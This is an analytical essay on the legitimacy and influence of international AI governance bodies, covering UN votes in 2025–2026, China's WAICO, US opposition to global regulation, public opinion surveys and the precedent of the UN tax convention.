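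A vote in late 2026 showed how little acceptance a lawfully adopted text can have. Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua put a resolution on civilian AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member. The resolution called for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed its monopolisation by a few companies and states. The Russian outlet CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* that the committee adopted the text by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, so 99 of the 178 participating states did not support it. Sponsors and opponents had equal votes, but the text clearly lacked general acceptance. A Russian diplomat accused Western governments of using tricks to delay decisions, but this is poor evidence of whether the sponsors were willing to compromise.

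The hardest case is a caucus that excludes a state hosting leading developers. If a caucus on model testing barred the United States or China, the damage to equal participation would be small, because the excluded government would keep its seat and vote in the forum and has far more diplomats than most. The greater problem would be general acceptance. A duty to test frontier models would fall mainly on companies in those two countries, so the caucus members would be writing rules for others to carry out. Governments that would have to enforce a rule have a strong claim to be heard on it, but not to decide it alone, because a dangerous model can harm people in any country.

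The reason for exclusion also matters. A group that bars China for its political system would keep it out even if it accepted every proposal on testing, whereas a group open to any government that supports mandatory testing lets the United States and China decide whether to join. Stubb and Støre took the second approach when they left their call open to other leaders. An excluded state may still refuse to accept the result, but its refusal bears on the group's legitimacy, not on whether the group broke a norm of the forum.

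### The American case against a universal role

The United States rejects a premise of the argument over caucuses, that some AI rules should apply to everyone. In September 2025, the day before the launch of the Global Dialogue, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the US position on global governance to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them.

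Kratsios offered American technology as the alternative. Other countries would build their own AI systems on secure American infrastructure, and American standards would spread with the exports. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States would work with like-minded nations instead of a central authority. In February 2026 he added that controls adopted in the name of safety could become tools of tyranny. According to New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance*, he also said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy.

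When Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, he relied more on democratic accountability. He said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI on their behalf, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." He opposed "a global regulator" but did not claim that the technology needed no oversight. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he listed work with frontier laboratories on testing new models, and clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities.

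The US administration is open to some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw potential benefits in working with international partners on some issues and said that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Accountability is the best of these arguments. Many governments that vote in the General Assembly have never won a free election, and American voters could not remove the officials of a global regulator. But Kenyans cannot remove the American officials who decide how thoroughly a developer must test a model that Kenyan banks will use. Kenya's parliament can regulate what banks in Nairobi do with the model but has little authority over how a company in California builds it, so Kratsios's advice works much better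 for a country with leading developers than for one without them.

The American objection also applies mostly to a global regulator, which does not exist. The Dialogue cannot regulate anyone, and the United States itself let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote a month before it denounced global governance at the Security Council. If the American view prevailed, though, the complaint against exclusive caucuses would no longer apply, because governments would coordinate with whomever they liked and there would be no common process to bypass.

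### What the figure of 118 countries shows

Others complain that too few governments have had a say. The evidence they cite most often is the finding that 118 countries were party to none of the main AI initiatives, which comes from the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Its members examined seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD
- the AI principles of the G20
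- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit of 2024

The 118 countries make up 61 percent of the UN's membership, and most of them are in the global South. The figure is good evidence that a minority of governments wrote the texts that shaped early discussion of AI governance. It also helps explain why so many developing countries wanted a forum at the UN.

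The companion finding, that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, is less informative than it looks. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to them all.

The figure of 118 does not show that these countries were turned away. The British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley, but countries outside the OECD can adhere to its AI principles, and many had not done so. The advisory body also left out regional and UN texts, so a country among the 118 could still have adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI or the African Union's strategy. The figure also counts Tuvalu and India equally. Because Brazil, China, India and Indonesia all belong to the G20, the share of the world's people left out was much smaller than the share of countries.

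All seven initiatives took place outside any universal forum. Governments outside the G7 could not vote on its statement, whereas a government left out of a caucus at the UN can still propose changes to the caucus's text and vote against it. The figure is therefore a weak argument against caucuses, though it is a strong one against leaving AI governance to clubs.

### China's case and WAICO

China has made exclusion its main complaint. In September 2025 it told the UN that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. A year later Fu Cong attacked the idea of "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique" in technology. He warned that rival groups would produce incompatible technical standards and so endanger global security, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A caucus of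 democracies that excluded China would be an obvious example of such a clique.

China also stands to gain from the arrangement it prefers. CSIS points out that making rules by international consensus would dilute American influence. Consensus would also let China block any rule that its own developers disliked. This does not make the complaint about exclusion wrong, but a government that sincerely wants every state to have a say may be less willing to let every state inspect its laboratories.

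The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's attempt to build a body without a values test. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xi Jinping presented it the next day as a response to the Global South's call. Guterres, who attended, said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

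Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement opens membership to all states and sets no criteria for applicants. A Council of the member states must approve each application, so it could in principle reject one. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so the other members could outvote China. WAICO's work covers civilian AI only. It is supposed to build capacity, match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

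The organisation has grown since the signing. By August it had 37 members, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none belongs to the G7 or the EU. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* puts the number of founding members at 38 in November 2026 and reports that China was the first to ratify. Russia has also accepted the agreement.

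The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. The Russian site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, says this happens on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. WAICO has already held its first summit, in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

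WAICO is more open than a caucus of democracies, but it is not universal in practice, since it has only 38 members, a fifth as many as the UN. One of the objections China raises against others also applies to WAICO. Magliveras describes it as a project that a single state devised and has so far carried out. A government that joins now accepts a founding text it had no part in writing, and it has less chance of changing that text than an outsider has of amending a caucus's draft in the General Assembly. SESEC leaves open whether the membership rules will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default. American officials hope to spread their own standards in a similar way, through exports.

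Some governments see no conflict between WAICO and controls on frontier AI. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to the organisation, and all three signed the September call for mandatory testing.

### A study of 15 institutions

A draft paper from June 2026 compares WAICO's entry rule with those of other bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded 15 AI governance institutions and texts by how they admit members and what they prioritise. Three of the five authors work at Tsinghua University's engineering department in Beijing and a fourth at its school of social sciences. They gave each body 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on several principles and combined five of the scores into an index:

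orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score that it leans towards sovereignty and development.

| How states get in | Bodies and their scores |
|---|---|
| Shared values | G7 Hiroshima Process (−1.5), Council of Europe AI convention (−1.5), Global Partnership on AI (−1.0), International Network of AI Safety Institutes (−1.0) |
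| Capability | OECD AI Principles (−1.0) |
| Club membership | Bletchley (−1.0), Seoul (−0.5), BRICS statement (+2.0) |
| Region | EU AI Act (−2.0), ASEAN guide (0), African Union strategy (+1.5) |
| Open to all | UN Dialogue and Panel (0), UNESCO Recommendation (+1.0), China's 2023 AI initiative (+1.5), WAICO (+2.0) |

All four bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, and none of the four open to all does. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership, no values test and a focus on development. They suggest it may work more as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on positions to take into larger forums, than as a rival source of rules.

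Their own scores do not show that a group needs a values test to focus on safety. Eight of the 15 bodies lean towards rights and safety, but only four of them have such a test. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which dealt specifically with frontier AI and has the same score as the network of safety institutes.

The index is also skewed towards positive scores. Three principles count positively and two negatively, so scores can run from −2 to +3, and a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's score of +1.0 may therefore reflect a broad text more than a preference for development. The formula also adds rights and safety together, so it cannot distinguish a human rights treaty from a programme for testing dangerous models, the distinction that matters most to a caucus on frontier AI.

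The evidence is also thin because the paper covers 15 prominent cases hand-picked from more than 100, and its authors did the coding themselves without testing whether other coders would reach the same scores. They published the scores and data, so others can check them. They coded WAICO from China's statements because its founding agreement did not yet exist.

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO, and events so far are consistent with all of them. Most of its members are developing countries, its agreement sets no political condition for joining, and its membership overlaps little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear to belong to both.

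## How club membership affects legitimacy

Other governments may doubt that a caucus should write rules for them, even if it respects every norm of a universal forum. They may have the same doubt about WAICO, which has no values test for membership. The doubt is about the group's legitimacy, a word with two meanings.

Normative legitimacy is the right to set rules, judged by moral principles such as justice and democracy. Sociological legitimacy is the belief, among the people concerned, that a body exercises its authority appropriately. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) draw this distinction in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* and then study sociological legitimacy. A dozen governments could listen to everyone with a stake, write sensible rules for testing frontier models, and still meet suspicion because of who they are. An organisation may also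 be popular without having a good claim to its powers.

Legitimacy of either sort can come from fair procedure or from good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew this distinction for the European Union, which he thought could justify its authority by letting people participate or by solving their problems. A caucus on frontier AI has fair procedure if outsiders can see and change its drafts, and good results if it makes severe accidents less likely. Such results are unusually hard to demonstrate because nobody can observe an accident that was prevented. The caucus would therefore depend more on fair procedure than a development bank does, since the bank can show people the roads it has built.

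### Whose belief matters

Excluded states matter because they vote on the caucus's text in the General Assembly and then decide whether to follow it. A government that thinks a small group had no right to write the text can easily use that as an excuse to ignore it.

The members' own citizens pay for the work and can vote out the ministers who agreed to it. Those ministers may overestimate public enthusiasm. In surveys in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States between 2017 and 2019, leaders in government, business, the media and civil society had more confidence in six large international organisations than the general public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, leaders averaged 1.8 and the public 1.4. The Philippines was the only exception, with the public slightly more confident than the leaders.

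AI companies are the third audience, because they would have to run the tests and hand over the results. Companies probably care less about how many governments wrote a rule than about whether those governments understand the technology, keep secrets and apply the rule to competitors. A small group of states got developers to sign the Paris declaration, but the declaration required so little of them that their signatures are weak evidence that they accept the group's authority.

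These audiences can want opposite things. For example, promising to keep test results confidential reassures developers but prevents governments outside the group from checking whether the tests were sound.

### The case for democracies acting together

In 2006 the Princeton scholars John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a "Concert of Democracies" in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*, a report on American security policy. Its members would sign a treaty promising to hold regular free elections, protect civil and political rights through independent courts, and never use force against one another. Ikenberry and Slaughter wanted governments to try reforming the UN first. If that failed, the Concert could authorise collective action itself, including military force, by a supermajority vote.

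The argument for giving a group of democracies authority is that an elected government has at least some authority to speak for its citizens, who can vote it out if they dislike what it signed. Unelected governments in the General Assembly cannot show that their people agree with how they vote. On this view, a text that 40 democracies support may have more consent behind it than one that passes with the votes of 100 governments, half of them unelected.

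Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the consent of states cannot by itself make an institution legitimate, because many states do not represent their people. They instead require the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also avoid committing serious injustices, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own rules and stated goals. It must disclose enough for outsiders to check and challenge its claims.

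The theory gives democracies a special role in judging whether an institution deserves support, but it does not entitle them to govern other states. A caucus on frontier AI that worked in secret would fail the theory's disclosure test even if all its members were democracies.

### Four objections

Decisions by the member states' governments also affect people in other countries. Kenyans cannot vote out the American officials who set testing rules, and they would have no more control over a group of democracies that left Kenya out. Accountability at home may even make decisions worse for people abroad, because it gives a government good reason to put its own voters' interests first.

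Supporters of these clubs can fairly argue that members who bind only themselves need only their own voters' consent. That consent is no longer enough when the same governments ask the General Assembly to recommend their standard to all states, or refuse to buy from countries that reject it.

In *The Club Model of Multilateral Cooperation and Problems of Democratic Legitimacy* (2001), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that for decades after the Second World War, ministers from a few mostly rich countries made international rules among themselves, one subject at a time. Trade ministers dealt with trade and finance ministers with money. They negotiated in private and brought the finished agreement home to their parliaments, which could do little except accept or reject it. This method succeeded in lowering tariffs, but it came under strain as developing countries demanded more of a say,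 campaigners demanded access, and trade began to overlap with subjects such as the environment and labour.

Secret negotiation weakens Ikenberry and Slaughter's democratic argument, which depends on voters being able to hold their governments to account. Voters cannot do that if they never learn what their ministers proposed or gave away. Governments would be tempted to negotiate in secret again over frontier AI, because some test results have to stay secret. A caucus could keep those results confidential and still publish its drafts, its reasons and the positions its members took.

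Choosing the members is also political. Ikenberry and Slaughter hoped to avoid this by letting countries select themselves through their treaty promises, but somebody would still have to judge whether each country had kept its promises. The organisers of the UN Democracy Caucus had to make that kind of judgement, and they offended several governments they left out. An organiser has a motive to be lenient towards a useful ally and strict with an awkward one, and excluded governments will suspect this even when it is untrue.

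The last objection is that many democracies do not want such a group. By 2008, some foreign-policy advisers in both American parties favoured a league or concert of democracies. Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy promotion, argued in *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008) that the plan rested on a false assumption. In *A League of Their Own* (2008), he described this as the assumption that democracies naturally work well together and that anyone besides the United States liked the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of his case (2008) adds that the largest problems facing the United States, including nuclear proliferation and climate change, required close cooperation with autocracies, which a league would antagonise. It also says that non-Western democracies had deep and legitimate differences with Washington over foreign policy.

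Part of this is out of date, because in 2026 it was a Canadian minister who called for a group of democracies on AI, while the United States was resisting any UN role. But the point about cooperation applies at least as strongly to frontier AI, because several of the leading developers are in China.

The Stanley Center's *America and International Cooperation* questions another premise of the league's supporters, that authoritarian governments are what stops the UN from acting. It suggests first asking what the UN does well and badly. The premise fits AI poorly, because the United States voted against the members of the Scientific Panel in February 2026, and a league of democracies would not have removed that obstacle.

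### What surveys show about membership and procedure

Philosophers can settle what ought to make a body legitimate, but finding out what people believe requires evidence. In late 2016, Dellmuth and colleagues ran an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some participants read a sentence crediting an international organisation with a good quality, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence in the UN on security, the UN on climate change and the International Monetary Fund.

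| Quality described in the sentence | Average rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Takes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Takes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Shares benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects are statistically significant, so procedure and results both matter. Although the effects look small, the largest is about as big as the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF among people who read no description. An equal say, the main attraction of a universal forum, had the smallest effect, which was not significant in any of the three subject areas taken separately. On climate change, none of the six sentences had a significant effect.

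These results do not show that the public is indifferent to exclusion. The experiment tested only favourable sentences, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. "The rich countries wrote this without you" might well have moved opinion further than "everyone had an equal say". Since the control group read nothing, some of the rise may come from hearing any praise of the organisation. The experiment also did not vary which countries belonged to the organisation.

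Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, tested membership more directly, with nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Participants compared designs for climate agreements, some limited to a small club of countries. The clubs tended to get little public support, but support rose when the design combined members-only benefits with sanctions against non-members. An AI caucus could copy this design by sharing testing tools only among members and restricting trade with other countries, but the measures that appealed to members' citizens would also confirm excluded states' suspicions of the caucus.

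People may also judge a club by whether they feel they belong to it. In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) used nine surveys and experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt to study support for humanitarian wars. Americans and Japanese tend to associate NATO with the liberal democracies, and its approval raised support in both countries, although Japan is not a member. Once NATO had approved, the Security Council's approval added little. In Egypt, approval from either body had little effect, and approval from the Arab League had more.

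If opinion about AI works like opinion about war, a group of democracies could gain legitimacy among the citizens of democracies without universal approval, but would gain almost none elsewhere. But citizens may look to allies for moral reassurance when deciding whether to support a military intervention, while they may care mainly about whether a software testing standard works.

Newer surveys cover AI itself. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each participant compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national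 or international.

Safety made the most difference. Proposals that put it first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. International proposals beat national ones by only about 3 points. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. So the two publics whose governments have the most say over frontier AI are the least attracted to international regulation, regardless of who belongs to the body that writes it.

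American opinion depends heavily on the question asked. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "None of the above". Among those who named an arrangement, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of private firms or the US government alone. Yet 72 percent of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

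Fathom's *AI Governance*, another American survey, helps to reconcile these answers. It found that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence fell sharply when the question stated that the United States would give up control. A "multinational partnership" sounds like something the United States would belong to and perhaps lead, but the September signatories have in mind something closer to an institution in which it could be outvoted.

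None of these surveys had people compare the same AI safety rule written by democracies, by a cross-regional group and by all UN members. Together they suggest that citizens of the member states would care more about what a caucus proposed than about which states belonged to it. They are weak evidence about excluded governments, whose diplomats have their own reasons to care about membership. The recent history of international tax is better evidence about those governments.

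### How international tax moved to the General Assembly

The OECD, most of whose members are democracies, wrote many of the modern rules on taxing multinational companies. Between 2013 and 2015 it worked with the G20 on measures against profit shifting, in which companies book their profits in low-tax countries. In 2016 it opened this work to other governments through the Inclusive Framework, which now has more than 140 members. The OECD promised newcomers an equal footing, but to join they had to accept minimum standards that most of them had not helped write.

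In October 2021 more than 130 members of the framework agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals and a new way to divide the right to tax the very largest. Kenya and Nigeria refused. African officials complained that the rules were too complicated for their tax authorities and would bring them little revenue.

African finance ministers called for a UN tax convention in May 2022. That autumn, Nigeria presented a resolution on behalf of the African Group to open UN talks on tax cooperation, including the possibility of a new framework or instrument. The United States proposed an amendment to remove that possibility. On 30 December the Assembly rejected the amendment by 73 votes to 50, with 21 abstentions, then adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *56th plenary meeting* (2022).

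The roll call shows that a shared political system had little effect on how states voted. All 27 EU members, Canada and Japan voted with the United States. Botswana, Ghana, India, Jamaica and South Africa voted against it, as did China and Cuba. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Norway and Uruguay abstained. Governments that agree on AI testing do not necessarily vote together on other issues either. Of the 20 states that signed the September 2026 call on frontier AI, twelve had voted for the American amendment, five had voted against it, two had abstained, and Kazakhstan had not voted.

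A year later the African Group asked for a convention outright. The Assembly's Second Committee approved the request in November 2023 by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed it in December by 111 to 46, with 10 abstentions. The EU's members, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States opposed it. Chile and Colombia voted in favour in the committee, although they belong to the OECD.

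Most opponents had softened their position by December 2024, when the Assembly approved the terms of reference for the negotiation by 119 votes to 9. The EU's members were among the 43 states that abstained. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the other states continued. The negotiating committee is due to give the Assembly a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes, in late 2027. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact in the same Assembly session.

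African governments objected to the results of the OECD's 2021 tax deal as well as the procedure, and they might have accepted the procedure if the deal had brought them more money. Unfair procedure alone therefore does not explain the OECD's loss of authority. That loss is also incomplete, since the OECD's rules remain in force in many countries. Its club has been no more able than the UN to bind the United States, since in January 2026 the Inclusive Framework agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax.

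The lesson from tax that applies best to AI is that governments that could join only after others had settled the basic standards did not come to regard those standards as their own, even with a formally equal seat. A frontier AI caucus that published a finished testing standard and invited everybody to adopt it would repeat the OECD's mistake. Including Kenya or Costa Rica in the first draft takes time but removes much of the complaint. Resentment can also take years to have consequences. The OECD's approach looked successful in 2021, with more than 130 governments supporting it, and the challenge in the Assembly came the following year.

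The comparison between tax and AI governance fails because dissatisfied governments have more power over tax. Every country collects taxes, so a government that dislikes the OECD's rules can tax foreign companies' local sales in its own way and accept the resulting dispute. A government that hosts no frontier AI developer has no comparable power over how a model is built, and a majority in the UN General Assembly would not give it any.

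Tax disputes are also about money, and one treasury's gain is often another's loss. All governments gain if fewer dangerous models are released, although they may fight over who pays for the testing and who gets access to the models. This should make an AI caucus easier for outsiders to accept. But the time it can take to replace a club's rules makes a caucus harder to accept. If the convention is completed on schedule, it will come 14 years after the OECD began its project. A caucus's testing standard could shape many generations of frontier models before outsiders managed to replace it.

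### What civil society groups from the global South asked for

Governments are not the only outsiders. Three days before the Geneva session of the Global Dialogue, two networks of civil society organisations declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) blames a handful of American and Chinese corporations that, by its count, control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for the industry, the networks argue, without the power to shape it or a fair share of the benefits. They asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

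- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the one-sided use of the South's labour and resources
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law under which all states share a duty but those with more means and more responsibility for the problem do more
- action against corporate impunity in the production of data and AI
- rules on data that serve global equity
- investment in publicly owned computing power for the world

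A seat in a caucus would meet none of these demands. The networks' complaint is about who owns the technology and who bears its burdens, so they could object as readily to a text that Kenya and South Africa helped write as to one from the G7. Severe harm from frontier models is not one of the five headings, though the demand on corporate impunity could cover it.

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, is more sympathetic to the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta welcomed the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair the first session. They also noted that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. But they found that the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel rarely identified who was responsible for the harms under discussion,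 whether frontier AI companies or governments that promote AI despite its drawbacks.

They also criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. Here they disagree with the governments that ranked capacity-building first before the session, many of which are from the same regions. An organiser who has won over a Southern government has therefore not necessarily won over that government's critics at home. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about the consent of states.

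Aneja and Gupta asked for three changes before the 2027 session. They wanted a formal process for bringing evidence from affected communities into the Dialogue's priorities and findings, and regular regional meetings with the money and authority to influence the agenda. They also wanted the Dialogue to move from principles to obligations for frontier AI companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable "red lines".

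States concerned about frontier AI could work with these groups on the last request, because it resembles the September call for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. A caucus that wanted the groups as allies would have to show them its drafts early and take evidence from them. Private meetings among governments, even a well-balanced selection of them, would repeat the arrangement the groups object to.

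## Influence over what a universal forum adopts

Governments that agreed with the civil society groups about obligations for AI companies would still need influence to get those obligations into a UN text. A group of states has influence when a forum's text or decision changes in a way it would not have without the group's effort. Influence is separate from legitimacy, because other states may respect or resent a caucus regardless of how much of a resolution it changes.

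The definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The political scientist Andreas Dür, writing in 2008 about lobbying in the European Union, described three ways to estimate influence despite this. Researchers can trace a phrase through successive drafts to find out who proposed it, ask negotiators which participants were influential, or compare the final text with what each side wanted at the start. All three can mislead, because drafts rarely name the author of a change, negotiators tend to overestimate their own part, and a government may get what it wanted only because many others wanted it too.

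A record of states voting together is even weaker evidence of influence. Suppose 40 states vote as a group for a text that passes by 150 votes to 10. If they had all voted against it, it would still have passed by 110 to 50. The group's votes did not determine whether the text passed, although its members may have shaped the text months earlier.

### Agenda, draft, vote and follow-up

A group can first try to influence the forum's agenda. Any member of the General Assembly can propose a draft resolution, and other governments then have to take a position on it. The September signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI. Until a member state proposes a draft resolution on this, no delegation has to take a position on the idea.

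Most of the bargaining happens over the draft. In June 2025 the facilitators of resolution 79/325 added a statement that it dealt only with AI in the non-military domain, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports. The Assembly never voted on that phrase separately, but it limits the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Russia's own resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, written the following year, also left out military uses.

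By the time of the vote, a group can do little more than propose an amendment, ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, or oppose the whole text. Western states tried the first two in the Assembly's Second Committee in 2024, on a resolution about information technology and development. The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality* records that an EU amendment to restore references to international law failed by 100 votes to 66. A United States amendment to restore wording from the newly adopted Global Digital Compact failed by 107 to 57. The EU then forced a vote on one paragraph, which the committee kept by 115 to 51. The committee then approved the resolution as a whole without a vote.

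States that lost the argument over a text often try again during follow-up, the stage after adoption that includes budgets, appointments and reviews. In December 2025 Russia proposed an amendment to the UN budget on funding for carrying out certain Human Rights Council resolutions. The General Assembly rejected it by 84 votes to 14, with 53 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

### The appointment of the Panel in February 2026

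The Assembly held its first recorded vote on the new AI bodies at the follow-up stage, when it appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel on 12 February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The United States requested the recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

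The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk's *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that the United States also objected because it thought the selection had been opaque and because it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

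Its usual partners wanted the Panel to go ahead. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea, asked the experts to protect their independence. Uruguay, on behalf of the G77, regretted the call for a vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in AI governance. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions.

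The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the Assembly's approval as overwhelming. That is true of the votes cast, but 72 of the 193 members neither voted nor registered an abstention. Some may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, and others may have been absent, so the result is weak evidence of their views.

The EU and its partners were on the winning side, but their votes were not needed. Cyprus spoke for 42 countries, one of which, Ukraine, abstained. Assuming the other 41 all voted in favour, the appointments would still have passed by 76 votes to 43 if they had voted against. The EU's influence on the Panel came during the drafting in 2025, when it helped to prevent a plenary of governments from being placed above the scientists.

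The United States had little influence on either measure. It got the Assembly to vote rather than decide by consensus, but the Assembly still appointed the same 40 people. The vote showed that American allies would publicly break with the United States over a UN body on AI, at least when they had already negotiated the body's terms and had to give up almost nothing.

After the vote, some governments made requests about how the Panel should work. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Such requests are not binding, but the experts receive them while they are still settling their methods.

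### The Russian draft of November 2026

In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Panel's members. On 24 November, the Second Committee approved Russia's resolution in support of the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The United States and Paraguay both opposed it, and this time US allies did too, including the EU, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

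Until 2026, the UN General Assembly passed its general resolutions on civilian AI by consensus. In 2024, *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, treated the American and Chinese resolutions as a sign of cooperation between the rivals.

The Russian text has 13 paragraphs. It reaffirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty". It also calls for protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* reports. Much of this repeats what other governments have already accepted. The objections were mostly to the effect the text would have on the process and to some of its emphases.

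| Delegation | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | In favour, as main sponsor | Governments should review the first year of the Panel and Dialogue together, and developing countries need access to AI |
| Mexico | In favour | Supported the text but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries still had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue |
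| Ireland, for the EU | Against | The text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive discussions |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
| United States | Against | The text favoured particular technologies and approaches |

These positions come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and Russia's also comes from its own mission's account. The separate process in Ireland's objection is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Cuba argued that developing countries should help write the rules for AI as well as use it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, complained that Western delays were most obvious on sharing technology and on development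 aid, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

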